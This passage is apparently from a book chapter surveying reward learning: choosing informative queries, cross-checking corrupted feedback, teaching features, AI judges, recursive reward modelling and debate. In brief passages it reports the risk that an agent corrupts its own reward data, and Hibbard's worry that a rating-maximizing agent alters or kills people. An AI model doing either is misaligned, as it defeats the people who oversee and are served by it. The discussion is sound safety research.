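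When actions lead from one state to another, the agent can save on query fees by not asking about states it can't avoid. Every game of chess starts from the same position, so knowing the value of that position can't improve a move. Krueger and colleagues tested this on a corridor with a fork at the end, where only the last two states are worth asking about. Methods based on the value of information did best there, but in a simple chain of states they asked too often and did worse than other methods. In the chain, not asking at all worked remarkably well when the fee was high. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe a layout with the fork at the start, where the agent should ask everywhere because every reward affects its first choice.

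### Comparisons that reveal the most

If utility is a weighted sum of known features, a program can choose comparisons that narrow down the weights quickly. In the earlier example about noise, seven well-chosen questions narrowed a range of 16 minutes to an eighth of a minute. With amounts picked at random, the engineer would have needed about 254 questions on average to narrow it as far, because earlier answers would already have settled most of them.

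Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, extended this idea to the continuous movements of robots and cars. Their program designs two movements and asks a person which one they prefer, choosing the pair so that the answer should rule out the largest volume of possible weights. In a driving simulator, it approached the right reward function faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't design their own.

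Questions that halve the space can be very hard to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be best. Asking whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second splits the range in half, but nobody can see the difference between those speeds.

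They also prove that showing the same movement twice removes the most volume. The method multiplies the weight of each candidate reward function by the probability it gives to the person's answer, and counts the total weight lost as the volume removed. If the two movements are identical, every candidate gives each answer a probability of one half. Half the volume is removed, which is the most that any pair can remove on average, but the relative plausibility of the candidates doesn't change. The method had worked in practice only because the computer's search usually stopped at another question before finding this one.

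Bıyık and colleagues propose choosing the question with the largest *information gain*:

information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's own uncertainty about the answer

Both terms are in bits. The first is high if the robot can't predict the answer. The second is how unpredictable the answer would still be if the robot knew the person's weights, averaged over the weights it considers possible. For two identical movements, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. If the person would certainly choose the first movement under half of the possible weights and the second under the other half, the gain is 1 − 0 = 1. If the person would instead pick the wrong movement a fifth of the time, the gain falls to 0.28 bits, and if they would do so 45 per cent of the time, it is only 0.007 bits.

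In simulations of four tasks, the information-gain method learned faster than volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues then had 15 people use two simulators and 12 people work with a real robot. Each person answered 30 questions per task, half from each method. Participants found the information-gain questions easier and, in the two simulators, preferred the behaviour that resulted from them.

If every question carries a penalty, the robot should also stop asking as soon as no question's information gain exceeds its penalty. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this is optimal for a robot that maximizes information minus penalties, because earlier answers never make a later question more informative. But the two unreliable answers about the vase show that earlier answers can make a later question more useful for deciding what to do. Information gain also counts everything the robot learns about the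 weights, whether or not it would change what the robot does. To set the penalties, the engineer has to express a minute of the owner's time in bits.

### How much these methods save

Choosing good questions takes computing time, and the person has to wait. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), designing comparison questions one at a time took 36 to 146 seconds each, depending on the task. Choosing them in batches of ten from a pool of 500,000 took about 3 seconds each. The ten questions that are best individually are often nearly identical, so the best methods also make the questions in a batch differ from one another. Random questions did poorly in the paper's simulations because many were redundant.

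Ten people then answered 150 such questions for each of two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into a basket. About 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for tossing. These are small numbers, but each task had only four features, which the researchers had written by hand. Participants also differed in their preferences, and one preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road.

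Many of the reported savings rely on a measure called *alignment*, which is 1 if the learned weights are in the same proportion as the true ones and falls as the proportions diverge. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, show that alignment only weakly predicts how well a robot will behave. Suppose the true weights on two features are 0.5 and 0.5. The estimates (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) both have an alignment of 0.98, but in one navigation task the second estimate lost more than six times as much reward as the first. In another task with a different destination, the first estimate lost more. Wilde and Alonso-Mora also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large even when alignment is arbitrarily close to 1. In simulations of three robot tasks, the average correlation between alignment and reward was between 0.41 and 0.45.

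A method that reaches a given level of alignment with half as many questions may not halve the number needed for good behaviour. Testing the learned behaviour itself in several environments gives better evidence.

### Questions about behaviour that hasn't happened

A program that asks only about what the agent has done learns about dangers after they occur. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, let people judge invented behaviour first. Their method, *ReQueST*, has these steps:

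1. A program learns a model of the environment from recordings, so that it can predict what each action leads to.
2. It uses the model to invent short sequences of events that would be useful to ask about.
3. A person labels each step in them as good, unsafe or neutral, and several neural networks learn to predict the labels.
4. The program repeats the second and third steps until the person is satisfied with what the networks have learned. Only then does an agent act on their predictions.

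Ideally the program would choose the sequences with the highest value of information, but calculating this requires working out how an agent would behave after every possible answer. Reddy and colleagues use four simpler criteria instead. The kitchen examples are illustrations.

| What the program looks for | Kitchen example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The networks disagree most | A towel lying near the hob | Settling unclear cases |
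| Highest predicted reward | An empty sink, with the plates in the bin | Finding situations the model overrates |
| Lowest predicted reward | The robot knocking over the vase | Collecting examples of danger, which are rare in recordings |
| Least similar to earlier questions | The robot standing still in a corner | Covering more kinds of behaviour |

For each criterion, the program searches for the sequence that maximizes

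usefulness by the criterion + λ × log(probability of the sequence)

The second term favours events that could really happen, and λ (lambda) sets its weight. With a low λ, the questions cover a wider range of events, but some may be too strange for people to make sense of. The best λ depended on the task. A low value was essential in a navigation task, while in a car-racing game it was best to show only events that were possible according to the model.

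Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users on these two tasks and on recognizing handwritten digits. In the navigation task, the agent trained in one corner of a map and was tested from the opposite corner, near a trap. ReQueST learned to recognize every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents whose queries covered only behaviour in the training environment failed 75 per cent of the time. Because the researchers designed this task so that ordinary exploration would rarely reach the trap, a fairer comparison is with queries about sequences drawn at random from the same model of the environment. ReQueST needed fewer queries than this random method on all three tasks.

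Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) later used feedback from real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. They trained an agent to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena, which in some versions had an edge the agent could fall off. People watched invented clips and drew a curve showing how good each moment was. The program chose 200 of the 700 clips by searching for the highest or lowest predicted reward. In the version with the edge, the agent collected two of three apples on average and had between 3 and 20 times fewer falls during training than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

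The curves took 10 hours of human work, but the model of the environment needed another 160 hours in which people explored the arena. At $20 an hour, the assessments would cost $200 and the exploration $3,200. The method is therefore most cost-effective when one model of the environment can be used for many tasks. The curves also rewarded the means instead of the end, as did the assessors who were pleased that dinner was on the way. The curves were based on distance from the nearest apple, so the policy with the highest reward would have been to walk up to an apple and stay there. The researchers had to program a separate bonus for eating it.

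### Checking assessments against each other

Being able to ask about other situations also helps when some assessments are corrupted before they reach the agent. Suppose a fault in the kitchen's wireless network turns every score the robot receives in the pantry into a 10. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot receives scores for standing in the pantry only while it stands there, so nothing contradicts the 10 and the robot stays.

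In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and others propose *decoupled* feedback, in which the agent can learn about the reward of one state while in another. For example, while the robot is at the sink or in the hall, where the network works, the owner could score how good it would be for the robot to stand in the pantry. Hypothetical questions like ReQueST's are decoupled in this sense.

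Their simplest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts the feedback the agent receives there. With decoupled feedback, the agent is told in both states that the first is worth 0 and the second 1. This must be true, because it could be false only if both states were corrupt. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives feedback about each state only while in that state. If it receives the same two values, three of the four combinations of true rewards are still possible.

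If up to q states may be corrupt, the agent can reliably learn about each state from either one place known to be safe or more than 2q places. The majority of 2q + 1 reports is always right because at most q of them are false. That means three reports per situation for one corrupt state and 21 for ten. If the fault is in transmission, the owner can judge once and send the same score from several places, so the extra reports take almost no human time. If the fault affects what the owner sees, each report needs a new judgment. For 1,000 one-minute clips at $20 an hour, 21 judgments each would cost $7,000, compared with about $330 for one judgment each.

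The proof guarantees that an agent which moves at random will eventually learn the true rewards. With 16 states, four actions and an average of five steps to get from any state to any other, though, the bound on how long this takes is about 86 billion steps.

Cross-checking also works only if the number of corrupt states is limited. If every report is wrong in the same way, the agent can't distinguish this from every report being right. For example, an owner who always overlooks security flaws in code will overlook them wherever the question comes from. Everitt and Hutter add that an agent may have a reason to corrupt the data. The reward model may penalize this at first, but an agent that keeps feeding it false data may eventually get high scores. They call it an open question how varied the data must be to guarantee correct learning.

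### Choosing comparisons for language models

Developers of language models can generate as many pairs of answers as they like and must choose which ones to send to assessors. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends pairs whose answers are nearly equal in reward, because they are the most ambiguous. Its bound on the number of comparisons adapts to how hard the particular set of preferences is to learn, whereas earlier methods mostly had worst-case guarantees.

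This need not conflict with the advice to ask easy questions, because a pair can be close for two reasons. Movements at 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second are close because they are nearly identical, so asking about them provides almost no information. A quick, noisy clean and a slow, quiet one may be close because the difference in speed offsets the difference in noise, and the owner's choice between them shows how much quiet they would give up for speed. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer that could go either way provides about five times as much information about the size of such a trade-off as one the learner could predict with 95 per cent confidence. This holds only if people's errors follow the model, which is doubtful for close choices.

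*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found that choosing comparisons deliberately was little or no better than picking them at random. The experiments trained models directly on comparisons of their own new answers. The selection method first picked requests by entropy, a measure of unpredictability, and then filtered the pairs of answers by the difference in their predicted rewards. The result held with several AI judges, including GPT-5. The paper attributes it to what the models had already learned in pretraining and to the variety of answers they produced, which left little to gain from careful selection. It tested only one selection method, on models with up to 7 billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently.

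The limit that Aouad and colleagues derived suggests another reason why any benefit is hard to see. If every response is relevant to every request, 67,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 4.86 standard deviations, and 134,000 allow 5. A method that made each comparison as useful as two random ones would barely improve the trained model. It could still save money, since 67,000 comparisons cost about $11,000 if each takes 30 seconds and people are paid $20 an hour. Selection can help much more for robots with a few known features, because the answer to each well-chosen question can halve the remaining uncertainty.

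### When the learner doesn't know what to ask

All these methods choose questions by using the learner's own features to calculate its uncertainty. Suppose the kitchen robot's features include where the towel is but not whether the hob is on. Every reward function it considers then gives the same score to a towel on a cold hob and a towel on a hot one. After a few answers that a towel on a cold hob is harmless, the robot confidently predicts the same answer for a hot hob. The information gain and the value of information are both close to zero, so the robot doesn't ask. Using several networks doesn't help, because they all lack the same feature and their predictions should therefore agree.

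Krueger and colleagues point out that a person asked about the agent's present situation can take account of things the agent's description leaves out. For example, an owner standing in the kitchen sees that the hob is glowing and objects to the towel. But the robot can't tell why it got a low score this time and a high one last time, and a model that allows for human error may treat the objection as a mistake.

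An invented situation contains only what the model of the environment can represent. If the hob was never on in the recordings, the model has no basis for generating a fire. Leaving a danger out of the recordings may matter less when it has visible warning signs. Rahtz and colleagues retrained their system on recordings without falls and found no significant change in safety. This is probably because people gave low scores to clips in which the agent came near the edge, so it turned back before reaching it. A robot without a heat sensor may get no such warning from a hot hob.

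An engineer might choose some of the questions at random, because random choices don't depend on the learner's confidence in its predictions. Random questions can reveal frequent, unexpected errors in the reward model, but they are unlikely to turn up a rare exception, such as the single dangerous combination of twenty features in the earlier example. Somebody who knows that hot hobs set fire to towels can instead tell the robot which features matter.

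## Asking people which features matter

Once a robot can measure a feature that matters, such as the heat of the hob, it needs few comparisons to learn the feature's weight. Shi and Knox count only about ten more comparisons when the number of known features goes from five to six. Without the feature, the robot can't use comparisons to learn when a towel is dangerous. Several methods therefore use part of people's time to find features, so that people have fewer whole situations to judge.

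### Noticing that a feature is missing

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) studies a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a table. When a person pushes the arm, the robot treats the push as a correction. Suppose the robot measures only the cup's tilt and its height above the table, and the person pushes the arm sideways because the cup is passing over a laptop. If the robot only adjusts the weights it gives those two features, it will attribute the push to tilt or height and learn a preference the person doesn't have.

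Their method, *feature expansive reward learning*, first tests whether the known features can explain the push. The robot works out how the push changed those features, then calculates the gentlest push that would have changed them in the same way. Its confidence in its features is proportional to

1 / (effort of the actual push − effort of the gentlest push)

where effort is the square of the force. Say the owner pushes sideways with a force of 5, and the arm also dips slightly, as it would have done under a downward push of 1. The difference is 25 − 1 = 24. If the owner had wanted the cup lower and had pushed almost straight down with a force of 1.1, the difference would have been 1.21 − 1 = 0.21, and the robot's confidence over a hundred times higher. When confidence falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature.

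The test can miss a feature that is correlated with a known one. If the owner pushes the cup down because its steam is reaching a smoke detector, height fully explains the push, so the robot learns to keep cups low in every room. Someone also has to be watching, and nobody teaches the robot about laptops until its arm comes near one.

### Teaching the feature by hand

To teach a feature, the person gives the robot *feature traces*, which are movements along which the feature steadily decreases. For the laptop, the person places the robot's arm directly above it and guides the arm away until the distance feels comfortable, then does the same in other directions and from other heights, without having to assign a number to any position.

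Every pair of points on a trace yields a comparison, because the feature should be stronger at the earlier point. The traces in one set of experiments had 31 points on average, which gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 pairs. A person who makes ten such traces, each with a single movement, provides 4,650 pairs, plus 90 pairs of starting points or end points that should have equal values. The 4,650 pairs contain much less information than 4,650 separate judgments would, since the order of neighbouring points determines the order of all the others.

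A small neural network learns the feature from these pairs through the Bradley-Terry formula, using the feature's value in place of the reward. The robot adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero, then adjusts that weight to fit the push it couldn't explain. People who knew the method well could teach simple features, such as height above the table, with four traces. They needed more traces to teach a feature for passing between two objects.

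Bobu and colleagues compared their method with deep inverse reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns the reward directly from demonstrations of the whole task. In three tasks, the robot lacked one feature that mattered. Their method received up to ten traces, and deep inverse reinforcement learning received up to ten demonstrations, which were about twice as long. The rewards learned with traces were closer to the true reward at every amount of data. They also improved with more traces, while deep inverse reinforcement learning showed no such trend with more demonstrations. But deep inverse reinforcement learning needs a lot of data, and ten demonstrations is very little. The researchers acknowledge that more might have made it less sensitive to the particular demonstrations.

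They also taught rewards from scratch, using up to 10 traces per feature and one to three demonstrations to set the weights. The other method received up to 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations, depending on the number of features. It eventually learned a good reward too when there was one simple feature, but learning the features separately worked better when there were two or three.

In a user study, 12 people with technical backgrounds taught three features by dragging a robot arm in a simulator with a cursor, giving ten traces for each feature. Their features were much closer to the experts' than to random ones. When the robot lacked only one feature, a feature taught by these novices led to a better reward than expert demonstrations on the physical robot did. When the robot had to build the whole reward from novices' features, the advantage disappeared. Errors that are tolerable in one feature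 can evidently add up across several, although the awkward simulator may also have contributed. The researchers told participants which features to teach, so the study doesn't show that people would have thought of those features themselves.

### When a feature matters only sometimes

A robot can measure the right feature and still use it wrongly. The distance between its arm and the hob matters a great deal when the hob is hot and hardly at all when it is cold, and a single weight on distance can't express this difference. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) point out in *Context Matters* that the owner values safety over speed just as much in both cases, and that the heat changes only how much distance affects safety.

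The method learns these two things separately. A *contextual feature query* shows a person two situations and asks in which one the robot better respects a named feature, such as distance from the hob. The person can also call them equal, as they should if the hob is off in both. A neural network uses the answers to learn a *calibrated feature*, meaning one adjusted for its context. The network takes the distance and the rest of the situation as input and outputs a value that varies with distance when the hob is hot but not when it is cold. The method then learns the weights from ordinary comparisons of whole situations. The reward is still a weighted sum, but it can represent some of the interactions that a weighted sum of raw measurements cannot.

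Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested this with simulated people on three tabletop tasks. The other methods learned shared features from general comparisons that covered 1 to 50 sets of preferences. Every method received 100 preparatory queries if one feature depended on context and 300 if all three did. With 5 to 10 further comparisons, calibrated features improved accuracy by up to 15 per cent over the other methods, and they needed about a tenth as many of these comparisons to match them. The advantage was smaller when all three features depended on context.

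The tenfold reduction does not count the preparatory queries. If there are 100 of these and a person then needs 10 further comparisons instead of 100, the total falls from 200 to 110, a reduction of less than half. The reduction approaches tenfold only if many people or tasks can use the same calibrated features. For ten people, the total would fall from 1,100 to 200.

A second study suggests that people can share calibrated features only in part. Twelve people each answered 100 queries about how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and another 100 about the heat of a stove. Six wanted the same general pattern for sharpness and seven did for heat, while the rest wanted variations. Participants thought the calibrated features matched their preferences better than the raw ones, and their ratings levelled off after about 50 queries. The session, including 50 practice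 queries, took 70 to 90 minutes, so calibrating a feature is practical for one household.

The queries in the simulations were random and sometimes left out important regions. Some calibrated features still changed with distance when the stove was off.

### Asking what decided a comparison

People who compare two situations can often say why one was better. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), people choose between two mushrooms and say which features decided the choice. If they mention only colour, the method treats the other features as having made no difference to that choice.

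The computer uses this assumption to create more data by swapping the unmentioned features between the two mushrooms and keeping the person's answer. Each mushroom has six features, so if only colour mattered, the computer can swap any combination of the other five, turning one answer into up to 2⁵ = 32 comparisons. People also say which mushroom they prefer on each feature, and the reward model learns from both kinds of answer. If all six features matter, there is nothing to swap, and in simulations the method helped most when few features mattered. It also beat plain comparisons on a flight-booking task with eight features, where GPT-4 extracted the relevant ones from people's own descriptions.

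Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people, assigned 12 to each type of question, and had each person answer 30 questions. Reward models again learned faster from the richer answers. People who described the important features reported no more frustration than those who only chose a mushroom, and the study found no significant difference in time. Groups of 12 are too small to rule out a moderate difference. Participants also knew exactly which features mattered because the researchers had given them a reward function to apply, whereas someone judging their own kitchen might not know.

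Swapping features can go badly wrong when the features interact. Suppose that on Monday evening the floor is clean, the hob is on and the towel is on the counter. On Tuesday evening the floor is dirty, the hob is off and the towel is on the hob. The owner prefers Monday and mentions only the floor, because neither evening was dangerous. The computer may then swap only the towel's position. This creates a Monday with a towel on a hot hob, and the data contain a false report that the owner prefers it. Peng and colleagues limit the risk by using only values that appear in the pair, but both towel positions in this example do.

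They also acknowledge that some preferences don't divide into features. Someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring separately about size, colour or bounce. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more recent, related method that uses reasons instead of swaps. People give reasons for their choices between clips, and the reward model learns to predict both.

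### Features that language models write

Saying "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" is faster than guiding a robot arm ten times. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a language model turns such a sentence into changes to the robot's features. It can add distance from the laptop as a feature, widen that feature to cover all electronic devices, and remove a feature that seems irrelevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl. The robot still learns the features' weights from demonstrations. In a simple navigation test that needed all three kinds of change, the method scored 0.99, where 1 is the best possible behaviour, while a method that could only add features scored 0.69.

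Twelve people who tried both methods felt that the more flexible one understood their intentions better. But they were correcting the robot towards preferences that the researchers had chosen and that most people share. The more flexible method relies on the language model's common sense, and its developers report that it breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. For example, if the wooden bowl is an heirloom, the model may remove the feature its owner cares about most.

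Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, use language models to propose the features before the agent acts. One model plays the people with a stake in the task and another plays a facilitator. They discuss what those people might want, keep the aims that the agent's observations can measure, and write a short program for each. For pandemic policy, the features might include the share of people who are critically ill and the severity of the lockdown.

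The method then collects comparisons of *imagined trajectories*. Each is a list of totals, one per feature, which a program draws at random from the range that is likely under the model. One list might combine few critical cases with a long, strict lockdown, and another might combine more cases with looser rules. The program chooses pairs that the remaining candidate reward functions rank differently, and limits the differences within each pair to two features so that the pair is easier to judge. Unlike the events that ReQueST generates, these lists don't come from a model of the environment and may describe something impossible.

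People could have filled several of the roles in this procedure, but in the experiments they assessed nothing.

| Role | Who or what filled it |
|---|---|
| People with a stake in the task | Gemini 3 |
| Facilitator | Gemini 3 |
| Programmer of the features | Gemini 3 |
| Author of the written aims | A language model, working from the reward function that counted as true |
| Judge of imagined trajectories | The true reward function in one experiment, Gemini 3 with the written aims in the other |

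Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues scored how well the learned reward ranked 500 real trajectories, with 1 meaning the correct order and 0 meaning no relation to it. On an insulin task with two alternative true rewards, 2,000 comparisons generated from the true reward gave scores of 0.74 and 0.71. With raw observations instead of the proposed features, the scores were 0.44 and 0.07. This is good evidence that a short list of sensible features makes comparisons more useful. The scores may be somewhat inflated, because the function used to generate the comparisons had been fitted to the same 500 trajectories. They also measure only the order of the trajectories, which isn't enough when outcomes are uncertain.

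When Gemini judged the pairs from a realistic statement of aims, the insulin scores were 0.85 and 0.89. When it wrote a reward function directly from the same statement, they were 0.27 and 0.79. On one traffic task, however, the method that used pairs scored about zero, which was worse than writing the function directly.

At 30 seconds each, 2,000 comparisons would take a person about 17 hours and cost $333 at $20 an hour. The researchers do not settle whether people could understand trajectories that may be physically impossible.

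### Whether people know what matters to them

Most of these methods rely on people to name or demonstrate what they care about. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* tested whether people know how they choose between options with several features. The weights people reported correlated with the weights that best fitted their choices, with average correlations of 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. Between a third and a half of people also identified their method of choosing entirely correctly, two to three times as many as expected by chance.

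Parents choosing schools knew less about their own decisions. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, the average correlation between how important parents said a feature was and its weight in their choices was 0.39. Using the weights they stated would have changed about 16 per cent of 2,828 choices. This is a reason to ask people which features matter but infer the weights from their choices. Both studies measured how well people knew the weights of features they were given, and knowing those weights is easier than noticing that a feature is missing from the list.

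People may also fail to demonstrate something they know. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, told 12 people to keep a mug upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and other people, and reminded them of these aims before each round. Participants then guided a real robot arm, which learned from their demonstrations. The learned reward improved only when the robot had first named the feature it was unsure about. It got slightly worse when people received no guidance or only watched the robot's current behaviour. The improvement was small, at 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot also always named the right feature, which it might not do outside an experiment.

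Merker and colleagues explain that the question is necessary because demonstrations can be ambiguous. If a person's demonstrations pass the laptop at many different distances, the person may not care about the laptop or may have been concentrating on the mug. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of warning sign to direct people's attention when they compare behaviour. Both methods must start with a list of candidate features.

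### From laptops to dignity and fairness

Distance from a laptop is an unusually convenient feature because the robot's sensor data already contains the information needed to compute it, people agree on what distance is, and researchers can check the learned feature against a formula. Bobu and colleagues doubt that people would know how to teach a feature as abstract as comfort.

Dignity is even harder. When a robot helps an elderly man with his meals, cutting up his food may be considerate if he asked for it and humiliating if he didn't, especially in front of guests. The robot's arm makes the same movements in both cases, so a trace through its positions can't distinguish them. His family could list measurable signs of respect, such as asking first and waiting for an answer. But these are surrogate features, and a robot could satisfy all of them and still be disrespectful, for example by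 repeatedly asking him the same question during dinner.

Fairness often depends on history. Serving one child first on a single evening is fair, but doing so every evening isn't. The features in Bobu and colleagues' experiments depend only on the present state, though an engineer could add a count of how often each child was served first. The parents might still disagree about whether fairness means taking turns or serving the hungriest child first. Their traces would then conflict, and collecting more wouldn't settle the disagreement.

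A robot could instead learn the dignity feature directly from people's judgments of how dignified various situations are. But if those judgments depend on context in many ways, learning the feature may take as many assessments as learning utility. People need to make fewer assessments when a value can be split into parts that are easier to judge than the whole, and nobody has shown that dignity or fairness can be split this way.

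No one can confirm that a list of features is complete. When a person pushes a robot to correct it, the push can reveal a missing feature, but only in a situation that has already come up. *Inverse reward design* instead makes the robot uncertain about its reward function in situations its designers didn't have in mind.

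## Having AI models do the assessing

Choosing good questions and asking about features both reduce the number of situations that must be judged. Engineers can also leave that number high and have AI models do most of the judging, while people supply examples, principles or checks. Reading the 65,000-token transcript from the earlier example takes about $68 of a person's time, but a model can read it for about 20 cents if the developer pays $3 per million tokens. For 1,000 transcripts, the cost falls from $68,000 to $195. This saving is useful only if the models judge roughly as people would.

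### Simulated people

Hibbard wanted an agent's utility function to cover full histories but accepted that real people could never rate them all. He proposed that a computer learn a model of each person and put the questions to the model instead:

1. Each person talks to an AI companion that communicates with nobody else. A learning program observes these conversations, and how people deal with one another and their surroundings, but takes no action itself.
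2. After a period that the designers choose, the program reports a model of the world, which includes a model of every person.
3. A second agent uses this model to simulate possible future histories, and asks each simulated person to rate each history from 0 to 1.
4. The agent averages the ratings and acts to bring about histories with high averages.

The model is probabilistic, so a simulated person may give different answers to the same question. The agent weights each answer w by its probability. For person d and course of events z, this gives

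u_d(z) = Σ P(w | z) × w

Suppose the simulated owner rates an evening with one chipped plate at 0.8 with probability ¾ and at 0.4 with probability ¼. The owner's utility is 0.7. If the owner's partner has a utility of 0.5, the household's utility is 0.6.

Hibbard uses two stages because learning human values takes a powerful AI system, but a powerful system may be dangerous until it has learned them. His learning program is scored only on how well its model fits past observations. He proves that reporting a false model doesn't improve its score, since the report can't change the past.

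Hibbard preferred this to written rules because he doubted that people can write their values down. He cites experiments in which men chose between photographs of two women's faces. The researchers sometimes secretly gave a man the photograph he had rejected, and many of the men happily explained why they had chosen it. Hibbard also compares values with language, which has too many special cases for rules to capture well. Programs that translated by experts' rules did worse than programs that learned from large samples of real translations. Rules are also ambiguous, and human judges could not settle every ambiguous case among the histories an agent considers.

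The photograph experiments are evidence against relying on ratings as well as rules. If people don't know what they prefer, we can't learn it from an accurate model of them either. Hibbard replies that such inconsistencies largely cancel out when averaged over many people.

An agent that maximizes ratings might change people so that they give higher ones. Hibbard therefore has simulations of today's people rate the future by exploring an interactive picture of it, so the agent gains nothing by altering people later. It also gains nothing by killing those who are hard to please, because a dead person's rating counts as 0. Hibbard concedes that people judge a future less accurately by looking at it than by living in it. He would also have the agent relearn people's values periodically, since nobody today would want to live by the prejudices of past centuries.

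The scale from 0 to 1 compares one person's utility with another's by stipulating that everyone has the same maximum influence. Hibbard considered having the agent maximize the lowest rating instead, following the philosopher John Rawls, but then a single inconsolable person could determine the outcome for everyone. He compromised on a curve that gives more weight to improvements in low ratings. If the curve is a square root, raising a rating from 0.04 to 0.09 counts as much as raising one from 0.64 to 0.81.

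Even a simulated person who rated a billion histories a second would need more than 30 years to rate all of the kitchen robot's roughly 10¹⁸ ten-step histories. Hibbard acknowledges that nobody could compute his equations exactly and suggests sampling. He also calls the design very intrusive, because a program must watch everyone closely enough to predict their opinions.

### Assistants that help people judge

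A model that copied a person perfectly would be no better than that person at judging work that is too long or too technical for them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) addresses this with *recursive reward modelling*. People first use an ordinary reward model to train an agent on a task they can judge. That agent then helps them judge a second agent's work on a harder task, the second helps them judge a third, and so on.

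One of their examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. At 240 words a minute, a person needs about seven hours to read a novel of 100,000 words. Assistants could summarize the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, so people can train the assistants by judging their work directly. If the assistants' reports come to 2,000 words, a person can read them in about eight minutes.

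The method assumes that a reward model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that judging work is usually easier than doing it. Computer science offers some support for the second assumption. Finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take an extremely long time, but anyone can quickly check a proposed route. Yes-or-no questions are an exception, since checking a bare "yes" can take as much work as answering the question. Leike and colleagues reply that people can ask for an explanation, which is typically easier to check than to produce.

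The reports also have to cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks whether the novel copies another writer's book, the author agent has no reason to avoid copying. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a list of things to check and another look for omissions. This helps, but as with a list of features, nobody can confirm that the list is complete.

They leave open whether errors accumulate from one agent to the next. A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose each round of training introduces errors in 1 per cent of judgments and also passes on m times the previous round's error rate. After k rounds, the error rate is

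1% × (1 + m + m² + … + m^(k−1))

If m is 0.5, the rate never exceeds 2 per cent. If m is 1.5, it reaches 13 per cent after five rounds and 75 per cent after nine. Leike and colleagues hope to keep errors from growing by using several agents at once or training agents to look for mistakes.

### Written principles and rubrics

Developers of language models more often write down what they want and have a model apply it. In *Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a model reads two answers to a request and picks the one that better fits a written principle. Developers then train a reward model on these choices, as they would on people's comparisons. They can also write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a particular task, each worth a number of points. A judge model decides whether the work meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points. A rubric for the kitchen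 robot might give 3 points if the dishes are in the cupboard and 1 if the floor is dry, and take off 10 if the hob is on.

A rubric is a weighted sum of features, like the simplest utility function, but its features can be anything a language model can recognize, which removes much of the work of measuring them. The sum still leaves out interactions between features unless somebody writes a criterion for them, such as "no towel on a hot hob".

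Judge models also apply the same rule differently depending on what else they are checking. *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem et al., 2026) demonstrates this with examples. In one, a user asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the answer calls it generally safe, recommends trying it for a few weeks and doesn't suggest asking a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule on regulated advice, but none when it checked the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec, a long document that contains the same rule.

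The inconsistency almost always made judges more lenient when the rule was part of a larger set, and it increased with the size of the set for every model in the study. Training the judges further and rewriting the rules more clearly both helped, but prompting the judges to reason in a structured way did not reliably help.

Inconsistency shows that one of the two judgments is wrong, but not which one. In the melatonin case, the stricter judgment looks right. An engineer might therefore have the judge check every rule separately, but with 100 rules this raises the cost of assessing a transcript from 20 cents to about $20. Also, if each check wrongly finds a violation 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, about 63 per cent of harmless transcripts will fail at least one check.

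Rules can also conflict. Anthropic gives the example of a user who wants advice on charging different prices in regions with different incomes. A model might put either business success or social equity first, and both are valid principles. Where the written principles don't settle such a conflict, training that relies on them gives mixed signals, and models resolve it in different ways. An earlier Anthropic study identified 3,307 distinct values that Claude models express in use. Those values form about 5.5 million pairs, so people could not write down a trade-off for each. Written principles can name the features that matter, but people or models still have to supply most of the weights.

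### Debates that end in one human judgment

*Debate* is a way for people to judge arguments too long for them to read. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who wins. In the original 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, the honest system might need an impossibly large amount of computing to defend the truth. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes this requirement for many problems. Its motivating example is a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions but paying experts to read every draft is too expensive.

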